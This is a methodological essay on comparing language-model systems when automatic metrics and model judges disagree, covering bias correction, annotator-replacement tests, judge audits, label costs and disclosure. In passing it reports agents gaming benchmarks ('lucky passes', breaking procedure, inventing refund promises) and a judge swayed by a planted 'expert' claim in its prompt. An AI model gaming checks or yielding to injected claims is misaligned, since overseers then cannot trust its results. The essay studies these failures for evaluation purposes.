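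Suppose a translator replaces an untranslatable pun with a new one. The new pun shares few words with the reference, and a judge that compares it with the source may mark it as a mistranslation. If it does, the metric and the judge both score a literal, unfunny version higher. A developer who labeled only the items where the two disagree would never see this one.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with short stories. The automatic metrics had correlations near zero with people's ratings of all 11 qualities. Model judges failed to track people's ratings of the most subjective qualities and favored their own stories.

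Adding more model judges may not reveal errors that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on seven sets of human ratings, and in every set the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated how comprehensive legal analyses were. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was 0.41, but each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33.

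Part of that gap may be due to disagreement among the human raters. The three raters had an alpha of just 0.09 for the same quality, so their average is a noisy measure. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. We would then expect even a perfect judge to correlate with that average at only √0.23, or about 0.48, and the actual judges' correlations were lower still.

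### Adding automatic scores to human labels

Once people have labeled a random sample, the developer can compare S and T with those labels alone. Combining those labels with the automatic scores for the remaining items can make the comparison more precise, even if the metric or judge that produced the scores is biased. This method is called prediction-powered evaluation, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply it to pairs of systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*

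Suppose people have scored both systems' outputs for L inputs, and the metric has scored those and U further inputs. For each input, let dY be the human score of S minus that of T, and let dF be the same difference in the metric's scores. The estimate is

estimate = mean dY (labeled) + λ × [mean dF (unlabeled) − mean dF (labeled)]

where λ is a weight. If the labeled inputs are a random sample, the two means in the brackets have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero. A metric that always favors S by 0.3 does so in both means, and the bias cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ.

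The bracket is useful because it shows how typical the labeled inputs are. If the metric favors S more on the labeled inputs than on the rest, and the metric tracks human scores to some extent, then S was probably lucky in the sample and the estimate should come down. The weight that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = ρ × (σY / σF) / (1 + L/U)

where σY and σF are the standard deviations of dY and dF, and ρ is the correlation between them. With this weight,

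variance = (σY² / L) × [1 − ρ² × U / (L + U)]

The first factor is the variance from human labels alone, and the factor in brackets is never above 1. If the correlation is zero, the best weight λ is zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels. If the correlation is negative, λ is negative and the metric still reduces the variance.

For example, suppose there are 200 labeled and 1,800 unlabeled inputs. The human differences average −0.10, a slight preference for T, with a standard deviation of 1. The metric scores S higher, by an average of 0.30 on the labeled inputs and 0.28 on the unlabeled ones, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The correlation between the human and metric differences is 0.4. The weight is therefore 0.4 × (1/1.8) / (1 + 200/1,800) = 0.2, and the estimate is −0.10 + 0.2 × (0.28 − 0.30) = −0.104.

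| Evidence | Difference, S minus T | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone, 2,000 inputs | +0.282 | 0.040 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Human labels alone, 200 inputs | −0.100 | 0.071 | −0.24 to 0.04 |
| Both combined | −0.104 | 0.065 | −0.23 to 0.02 |

The metric has its own scale, so only the sign of its difference is comparable with the other two. The metric alone gives a narrow interval, but with the opposite sign from the human estimate. The combined interval is a little narrower than the one from labels alone but still includes zero, so the developer can't yet conclude that T is better. If the estimate stayed at −0.104, excluding zero would take about 310 labels with the metric and about 355 without it.

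A metric reduces the number of labels needed by the same percentage as it reduces the variance. In this example that is 14%, so 200 labels with the metric give the same precision as about 234 without it. When there are nine unlabeled inputs for each labeled one, the saving depends on the correlation as follows.

| Correlation of metric and human differences | Labels saved | 200 labels are worth |
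|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 207 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 234 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 296 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 472 |

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of human-scored translations from WMT. They treated each full set as the truth, repeatedly drew small labeled samples from it, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true difference. Intervals from the GEMBA judge's scores alone contained it only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined those scores with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from labels alone.

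MetricX and BLEU both saved annotation, but MetricX saved substantially more. When Gao and colleagues ranked all the metrics by average saving, the ranking differed considerably from the usual ones, which are based on how well metrics order whole systems, and was closer to rankings based on single outputs. A developer choosing a metric to save annotation should therefore look at how well it tracks differences on individual inputs.

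Typical savings in human labels are modest. The correlation between metric and human score differences, averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, was 0.17 to 0.25 depending on the dataset, and a correlation of 0.25 saves at most about 6% of the labels. Metric and human scores correlated more strongly within a single system, at 0.27 to 0.43. Even so, scoring both systems on the same inputs was more precise than using separate inputs in nearly every case.

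A published correlation can also overstate the saving if it comes from outputs of widely varying quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert scores for translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. On a text where quality varied widely, BERTScore's correlation with the experts was 0.85. The correlations for all the texts combined came entirely from that one text. The metrics couldn't distinguish between good translations, which is what a developer choosing between two good systems needs them to do.

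*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends discarding a judge if its squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2. The metric in the example, at 0.16, would fail this test. In theory, a metric with the best weight never makes the estimate worse, but the developer has to estimate that weight from the labels. With few labels, the error in that weight can cancel the small gain from a weak metric.

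Gao and colleagues found that when there are few labels, the standard test, which assumes a normal distribution, can give significant results too often. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to estimate how large a gap would arise by chance.

The method also assumes that the labeled inputs are a random sample. The 60 conflicts and 40 agreements from the earlier example were not sampled randomly, so to reuse them, a developer would have to apply the estimator within each group and combine the results with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

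### Correcting a judge's pass rate

When the judge returns pass or fail, human labels can also measure its errors. Let r be the share of a system's outputs that the judge passes, and let a be the share that really are good. As before, p is the share of good outputs that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and f is the share of bad outputs that it passes (1 minus its specificity). Then r = p × a + f × (1 − a), which gives

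a = (r − f) / (p − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the correction gives these results for S and T.

| System | Judge's pass rate (r) | Good outputs passed (p) | Bad outputs passed (f) | Corrected rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| T | 76% | 85% | 10% | 88% |

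The judge puts S ahead by four points, but the corrected rates put T ahead by eight. S's pass rate happens to be right, because the number of bad outputs the judge passes equals the number of good ones it fails. T's pass rate is too low, because the judge fails many more good outputs than it passes bad ones.

The developer has to estimate p and f separately for each system. Averaging them across the two systems would give 87.5% and 25%, and the corrected rates would be 88% for S and 82% for T, with S still ahead. Using the same p and f for both systems cannot change their order as long as p is larger than f, because both rates are then corrected by the same increasing function.

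Error rates differ between sources of text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), two model judges checked reports on a humanitarian disaster, some written by professionals and some by models. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa with the human labels was 0.76 on the professional reports but 0.47 on the machine-written ones. The Gemini judge's kappa was 0.86 on the professional reports and 0.73 on the machine-written ones. There were only 50 items of each kind, but a developer who had checked Luna only on the professional reports would have greatly overestimated its agreement with humans on the machine-written ones.

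The correction fails when p and f are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. For Im's original judge, they were about five points apart, so a one-point error in its pass rate would become a 20-point error after correction. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a judge called all 105 responses faithful. It matched the human labels on 102 of them (97%) but missed all three inaccurate ones, and its kappa was 0. Its p and f are both 100%, so the correction would divide by zero.

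Estimating the error rates also adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 random outputs from each system and the judge rates 1,000 others. S's corrected rate then has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and T's eight-point lead has a margin of error of about 13 points. The pass rate calculated directly from the 200 human labels for S has a standard error of only 2.8 points. When the labeled sample is random, the developer would therefore do better to use the labels directly, or to combine them with the judge's verdicts in the prediction-powered estimate, which lowers the standard error to about 2.5 points.

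The correction is more useful when the labeled outputs aren't a random sample, as when a developer plants errors in good outputs to measure how many the judge catches. But the result is then reliable only if the judge catches planted errors about as often as natural ones.

### Whether a judge can stand in for a rater

A developer may also want to know whether the judge can replace human raters in later comparisons. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks statistically whether the judge's labels match the other people's labels at least as well as that person's do, within a set margin. The margin allows for a slightly less accurate judge because its labels cost much less.

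Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt.

Comparing the judge with one person at a time avoids the common mistake of measuring the judge against a majority vote but people against each other. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right yes/no label 80% of the time, independently. Any two raters then agree on 68% of items. The raters' majority vote is right 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 74% of items. The judge therefore appears better than the raters, even though it is exactly as accurate as each of them.

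In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a judge's kappa with the majority of four experts was 0.71 on one quality, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.40. This doesn't show the judge was better than an expert, because the judge was compared with the majority and the experts were compared with each other. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring the judge's agreement with each annotator separately. OpenAI's o3 had a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with each of three annotators, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 they had with one another.

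Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labeled car features, only 108 of the 1,301 tasks had labels from two people. The model's kappa with people was 0.68 over all the tasks, and the kappa between people was 0.64 on those 108, so the two figures come from different samples. The paper claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

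Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapt the test to such data. Each item needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three with the judge's label, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement.
3. Add a margin to the change in alpha, equal to 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).
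4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repeats.

For example, human raters had an alpha of 0.60 on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. The margin at that level is 0.04, so alpha has to be reliably above 0.56 when a judge replaces one of the raters. Alpha rose to 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement, but GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, which is below the threshold.

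Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With each model's best prompt, the number rose to 95, although picking the best of several prompts on the same items gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. The task mattered most. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four others, including one about persuasion.

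On one image dataset, Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with the correct labels. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt, of which nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. In most cases, about 100 items were enough.

The test is not very informative when people barely agree. At a human alpha of 0.05, the margin is 0.095, so the judge could pass even if alpha fell below zero. In simulations, a model that labeled at random started to pass once human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that no test based on human labels can detect an error that the people and the model share.

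A developer with even fewer labels can sometimes check only the ranking of the models. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a company that had as few as 25 labeled outputs per model, and proposes a way to infer the ranking from labels that don't overlap.

A judge can pass either test and still be unsafe for choosing between S and T, because both tests pool the labels regardless of which system wrote each output. Suppose each rater departs from the consensus on 10% of pairs, half the time in favor of S and half in favor of T. A judge that also departs on 10% of pairs, but always in favor of T, could pass as a typical rater. If T really wins 47% of the pairs, it would win 57% by the judge's labels. The developer therefore also needs to use the labels from the earlier calculations to check that the judge's errors don't favor one system.

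### Fitting several instruments to human ratings

A developer can combine a metric and a judge instead of choosing between them, and use human ratings to set the weights. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for new tasks with fewer than 100 ratings. A model first writes criteria for the task and turns them into prompts for a judge. The system then adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48, scores the rated outputs with all the prompts and metrics, and fits a regression that predicts the human ratings. It keeps the prompts and metrics with the largest weights and fits the regression again.

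Ordinary regression does badly when there are almost as many instruments as ratings and the instruments measure similar things. AutoMetrics therefore uses partial least squares, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most closely with the ratings.

The next table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings for three of the study's five tasks. The judge in the third column received the same instructions as the human raters.

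| Task | Model used as judge | Judge alone | AutoMetrics | Best existing metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Qwen3-32B | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | Qwen3-32B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Travel plans | Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Travel plans | GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The combination did much better than the judge alone on product descriptions, but barely better on helpfulness. On travel plans, it ranked first with one model and last with the other. Both rankings are uncertain because that dataset has only 72 rated plans and the results varied widely between runs. The models are also old, and combining stronger judges with other instruments might help less.

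Even the best correlation in the table is below 0.4, so a fitted score can't replace human labels when two systems are close. But it can serve as the metric in the prediction-powered estimate, which is unbiased whatever score it uses. The developer would need to fit the weights on one set of labels and compare the systems on another. Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics as a reward for improving systems, and a score used this way is no longer independent of the system.

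### When raters disagree

All of these methods treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree. If their errors are random, they mostly make the results less precise. For example, the three people who rated the legal analyses all ranked the three versions of the system in the same order, despite their low agreement on comprehensiveness.

Random errors by raters can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose the raters who labeled the 60 conflicts each gave the wrong answer 15% of the time, regardless of which instrument was right. They sided with the judge on 70% of the conflicts, so the judge must have been right on about 79%, and its lead in accuracy was 17 points instead of 12. But errors that the raters share with the judge, such as overrating confident writing, make the judge look more accurate than it is.

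A developer could try to estimate each rater's errors and adjust for them, but this takes a fairly large panel. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates error patterns for experts and crowdworkers. With one rater of each kind, the two patterns were barely distinguishable. With one expert and three crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' pattern emerged but the expert's was still unclear.

Raters can disagree without either being wrong, because instructions sometimes support more than one reading. For example, one rater may think that a summary of a complaint must mention the date, while another thinks it is optional. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that the usual practice of merging several ratings into one correct label ignores this. A judge that follows the minority's reading then loses points for a defensible answer. The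 developer can clarify the instructions, or let raters mark every answer they would accept and count the judge as wrong only when it gives none of them.

Raters may also differ in how much they like each system. The earlier standard errors reflect the choice of inputs but not the choice of raters, and Gao and colleagues note that their method doesn't model disagreement between annotators. Suppose the average preference for S over T varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2. With three raters, this adds a standard error of 0.2/√3, or 0.12, which is larger than the 0.065 in the prediction-powered example. Having the same three raters label more outputs wouldn't reduce this added error, but dividing the 200 inputs among 12 raters would reduce it to 0.06 without more labels.

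## Choosing which result to act on before deployment

Developers who look at the scores first can usually find one that favors the system they already prefer. If two systems are equally good and five instruments have independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one instrument favors any given system. It is safer to settle as much as possible beforehand, in this order:

1. Name the target quality and the costliest error, and give every other kind of error a weight relative to it. For a customer-service assistant, the quality might be correct answers about refunds, and the costliest error might be promising a refund that doesn't exist. Leaving out a detail might count a tenth as much.
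2. Choose one instrument to govern each quality, and set a limit for the costliest error.
3. Score both systems and run the tests for noise, mix of items, length, style and tuning.
4. Estimate what each possible mistake would cost, and buy human labels if they could change the choice.
5. Release the new system, hold it back or try it on a small share of users.

The limit in step 2 rules out any system that exceeds it, however well that system scores otherwise. If the company accepts at most one invented refund per 1,000 conversations, showing with 95% confidence that a system is below that rate takes about 3,000 conversations without a single invented refund. Checking for rare errors therefore requires a large test set or one that targets them.

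The tests in step 3 often settle the matter without new labels.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| At least one interval includes zero | Treat the systems as equal on that quality, and decide on the other qualities, price or speed |
| The instruments agree within each type of input | Weight the types by expected use |
| One instrument responds to wording, length or layout | Ignore it for this comparison |
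| Each instrument is right about a different quality | Apply the weights for each kind of error from step 1 |
| Developers tuned one system on an instrument | Rescore both systems with a held-out instrument |
| The cause is still unclear | Go to step 4 |

### Short answers and medical advice

Step 2 requires a rough idea of which metrics and judges work for which task. Lexical scores do best on short factual answers. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about the geography, culture and history of Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, collected from native speakers who grew up there. Most of the reference answers are short phrases, such as the name of a singer or a cave. Two people checked whether each model's answers were correct, and the table shows how well automatic scores correlated with their verdicts. The model judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which saw the reference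 answers.

| Instrument | Ranking models, text questions | Single answers, text questions | Ranking models, photo questions | Single answers, photo questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | – | 0.67 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | – | −0.27 | – |
| Judge | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Libovický and colleagues write that the lexical scores are above 0.85 for ranking models on text questions, but in their table only chrF reaches that level. They attribute the high values to the many names in the answers, because matching a name exactly means more than matching a phrase in a translation or summary.

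The rankings cover only about five models per language, and one model often led the others by 15 to 20 percentage points, so the order was fairly easy to get right. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1. The judge's lead over chrF on text questions is therefore equivalent to less than one such swap per language.

The judge's errors were also relatively harmless, because they mostly cancel out when two systems are compared. It wrongly accepted about 5% of the text answers and wrongly rejected about 4%, and it tended to misjudge the same questions whichever model had answered.

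Medical advice is harder to score. In *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), experts rated answers to patients' questions, some with photos of wounds or skin conditions. On the three English datasets, the best judge had an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.43 with the ratings of single answers, compared with 0.18 to 0.26 for the best lexical score. On the skin questions, the three general-purpose judges correlated better with expert ratings of factual accuracy (0.32 to 0.39) than of completeness (0.17 to 0.23), which fits the difficulty judges have with omissions.

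The judges' advantage was less consistent in Chinese. ROUGE-2 tied with the best judges at 0.38 on the skin questions, and BERTScore beat them by 0.36 to 0.30 on a set of doctor–patient dialogues. But the rater there was scoring how well answers matched the reference answer, which suits a metric that compares texts. The judges were 2024 models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written some of the answers they rated, so newer or more independent judges might do better. On this evidence, a judge can reduce the number of expert labels a developer needs for medical advice but shouldn't replace the experts.

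### Checking the outcome directly

A program can check the results of code and of agents that change records. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge reads a proposed software fix and decides whether the project's tests would pass. A developer who has the project can run the tests instead. A program can also compare an agent's final database with the correct one. How well the output is written doesn't affect either check.

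Letting the program make the comparison is safer than giving a judge access to the database. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge queried a database after an agent had moved customer data. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had succeeded, but its prompt also mentioned an expert who had supposedly found that the agent failed. The judge deferred to the expert and returned a fail with a stated confidence of 0.7.

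When there is no correct final database to compare against, simpler rules still help. One of the judge prompts in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes the rule that an agent can't have completed a task requiring a change if it only made requests to read data. A program can apply this rule without a model judge.

A direct check should therefore outrank both the lexical score and the judge on whether the task succeeded, but it doesn't measure other qualities. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites "lucky passes" on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and customer-service agents that succeeded by violating procedure. Its own outcome check ignores the agent's reply, so a correct refund followed by an invented promise counts as a success. A judge given the policy and the database record can check the reply for such promises. Tests cover only the cases someone wrote down, and they don't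 measure how easy code is to maintain.

The next table combines this evidence with results from earlier sections.

| Task | What should govern | Evidence | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | A judge with the reference; chrF for a first ranking | Correlations of 0.95 and 0.87 with people when ranking models (Libovický and colleagues) | Small differences between models |
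| Summaries | A judge for wrong or added facts; a fact list and people for omissions | Judges scored the flawed clinical note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs for wrong or added facts, 50% to 63% for omissions (Fox and colleagues) | Facts missing from the list |
| Translation | A judge that neither developer used for tuning | System-level agreement with raters of 0.849 for GPT-4.1 and 0.770 for BLEU (Lavie and colleagues) | Errors in single translations; literary style |
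| Code | Running the tests | Direct check of behavior | Untested cases, security, readability |
| Expert advice | Experts, with a judge to save labels | Best average correlation of 0.43 in English (Yim and colleagues) | Errors the experts share |
| Agents that change records | Comparing the final records with the correct ones | Passed none of 11 forbidden writes, while GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 (Im) | Invented promises, broken procedure |

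The row for summaries has the weakest support, because clinical notes are only one kind of summary.

### Auditing a judge before it governs

A judge that works in a published study may still fail on a company's own outputs. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as false claims or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that these judges failed 140,000 responses over six months, and that a second model didn't confirm 94% of those failures. On 2,482 invented test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. When so few flags are correct, comparing two systems by their flag counts mostly compares how often each sets off a false alarm.

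The team ran most judges up to five times and raised a flag only if every run returned a fail. It also chose a judge model for each kind of failure and made most of the rubrics more lenient, for example by requiring that a failure be unambiguous or that it dominate the response. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same test cases, and 43 of them (49%) were correct.

These figures probably make the new setup look better than it is. The team chose it based on its results on those same cases, and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The team also made all three changes at the same time, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

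To check that the judges could still catch serious problems, the team planted 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. The new setup caught all of them. But 13 of the 21 judges had already caught all of theirs before the changes, so most of these tests were easy. With only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, and requiring a unanimous verdict makes this difference matter more. Suppose a single run of the judge flags a good response 30% of the time, a subtle failure 80% of the time and a blatant one 99% of the time. If five runs are independent, all five flag the good response 0.2% of the time, the subtle failure 33% of the time and the blatant one 95% of the time. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses about two-thirds of subtle failures, and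 a test that plants only blatant failures would not reveal this.

In *trajectory-judge*, a judge that checked each step flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which an agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 suspect episodes from the agent's own runs. Both samples are small, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, MagicSchool's perfect score is weak evidence of how many subtle failures its judges now miss.

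Rohlfs and colleagues accept this tradeoff because their flags go to analysts who decide on product changes, and other safeguards handle live conversations. They say the unanimous rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. When misses do more harm than false alarms, one fail verdict should be enough to send an output for review. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET center at the National University of Singapore, compares majority voting with a similar "minority veto". A regression that used human labels to correct each judge's bias did better than either, even with the smallest amount of labeled data.

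Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Stability: run the judge several times on the same outputs and measure how much its scores vary.
- Validation: compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Multiple judges: have separate judges score separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output.

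The first two parts cover reliability and agreement with people. Separate criteria help keep good formatting from raising a score for accuracy. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Lagonsin reports that Google recommends using it to spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review, but this check misses errors that the models share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of another judge's 84 errors.

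*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), an article from Amazon, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This reduces double counting, but correlation alone doesn't show whether the judges are accurate or make the same errors.

None of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, measures the judge's errors separately for each system, which is the most important check when choosing between S and T. The number of labels also matters. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, suggests 30 to 50 human-rated examples. If a judge agrees with people on 45 of 50, its true agreement could be from about 79% to 96%. Fifty examples are enough to reveal a bad prompt, but with 25 outputs from each system, they would rarely reveal a bias toward one of them.

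### When more labels are worth their price

Suppose a company uses S and is considering T. S scores higher on ROUGE-L, but the judge rates T higher, and the tests haven't shown why. In 20 earlier conflicts of this kind, human raters agreed with the judge 15 times, so the company puts the probability that T is better at 75%. If T is better but the company keeps S, it expects to lose $30,000 in staff time over the next quarter. If S is better but the company releases T, it expects to lose $120,000 in refunds and corrections.

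Expected cost of releasing T = 0.25 × $120,000 = $30,000

Expected cost of keeping S = 0.75 × $30,000 = $22,500

The company should keep S for now, even though T is probably better. Releasing T makes sense only when the probability that T is better exceeds 120,000 / (120,000 + 30,000), or 80%.

Perfect information would save the company the $22,500, so no number of labels is worth more than that. To estimate what a given number of labels is worth, we have to assume how often raters prefer the better system. Suppose they do on 55% of inputs, and each label costs $10. The company starts from odds of 3 to 1 that T is better, multiplies them by 0.55/0.45 for each label in T's favor, and divides them by the same amount for each label in S's favor. It releases T if the final odds are above 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that T is better. With an even number of labels, T needs a lead of at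 least two.

| Labels | Price of labels | Expected cost of a wrong choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| 50 | $500 | $12,300 | $12,800 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $8,200 | $9,200 |
| 200 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 400 | $4,000 | $1,200 | $5,200 |
| 800 | $8,000 | $100 | $8,100 |

The first 50 labels cost $500 and save about $10,200. Going from 200 to 400 labels still saves more than it costs, but going from 400 to 800 costs $4,000 and saves only about $1,000.

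These results depend on how often raters prefer the better system. If they preferred it on only 52% of inputs, 400 labels would leave an expected cost of about $10,900. A wrong choice would usually cost less when the difference is that small, so the company should revise the preference rate and the cost of a wrong choice together. The 75% estimate comes from 15 successes in 20 conflicts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, a range that includes the 80% threshold.

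Labels are no use if they can't change the decision. If the company were already 99% sure that T was better, ten labels that all favored S would only lower that to 93%, and the company would still release T.

A limited trial is another way to learn more. Suppose T serves 5% of customers for two weeks of the 13-week quarter, and the costs build up evenly. If S is better, the trial costs about $900. If T is better, delaying its release to everyone else costs about $4,400. The expected cost of the trial is about $3,500, the cost of 350 labels.

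In a small trial, the company can see things raters can't, such as whether customers call back. But keeping the trial small limits the damage only when harm depends on the number of users. A single mistaken bank transfer or piece of dangerous medical advice could do serious harm on the first day.

### Whether to retire lexical scores

The organizers of the 2022 WMT metrics competition subtitled their results "Stop using BLEU", and reversals like those described earlier have since strengthened the case for dropping lexical scores. In *North Small Translate*, Cohere compared evaluation methods with its own human annotations of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages and found that model judges agreed with the annotations much better than older metrics did. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) calls trained neural models the most successful automatic metrics for translation, but it comes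 from developers of such a model.

Printing a discredited score also has a cost. Readers will use it, and developers can cite it whenever it suits them.

The evidence for translation is more mixed than Cohere's result suggests. At WMT25, model judges did better than automatic metrics only at ranking systems, not on single segments, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also notes. Cohere measured agreement on single segments but presented its result as confirming the WMT25 findings. It also used different judges, a different prompt and different annotations, any of which could explain its result.

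The best argument for keeping lexical scores is that they don't change by themselves. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product hadn't got worse. If a company tests its product on the same inputs every day, a steady ROUGE score during such a drop would suggest that the judge had changed rather than the product.

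Rescoring a few hundred stored outputs with the judge is a more direct check. If the scores for these unchanged outputs also fall, the judge has changed. The lexical score costs almost nothing and needs no vendor, so a developer who already has references can use it alongside rescoring.

Using the score as an alarm requires a threshold and a planned response. Suppose ROUGE-L on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the last ten accepted versions. A fall of more than 1.2 points, or three standard deviations, could then prompt someone to read 20 outputs. The cause may be empty replies, truncated text, the wrong language or harmless rewording. A steady score doesn't prove that the outputs are good, because an extra "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing the score.

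Using a lexical score this way avoids its most harmful use, which is ranking two systems. Developers should stop ranking systems by lexical score except where human ratings have shown that it works, as with short factual answers. Where they don't have references, writing them just to calculate ROUGE isn't worth the effort, because checks for length, language and empty replies catch many of the same failures.

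### What to disclose

When an automatic metric and a model judge disagree, a report should give both results, including the one the developer decided not to follow. It should also say which one the developer chose to rely on and when it made that choice.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quality and costliest error, with the date of the choice | Correct refund answers; inventing a refund; chosen before scoring |
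| Both results with intervals | ROUGE-L favors S by 1.8 points (0.9 to 2.7); the judge prefers T on 55% of 1,000 inputs (52% to 58%) |
| The judge | Exact model version, dates, full prompt, number of runs, order of answers |
| The judge's errors for each system | Correct outputs passed: S 95%, T 94%; flawed outputs caught: S 70%, T 72% |
| Human labels | 400 inputs chosen at random, blind raters, T preferred on 56% (51% to 61%) |
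| Tuning | T's developers used an earlier version of the judge to choose between candidates |
| Decision and assumed costs | Release T; a wrong release would cost four times as much as a wrong delay |

The fourth row lists two error rates instead of a single accuracy figure, as *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) does. A judge that passes everything can look accurate when few outputs are flawed.

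Developers should also publish the outputs where privacy allows. Vendors replace judge models, and without the outputs nobody can check whether a new judge would reach the same result.
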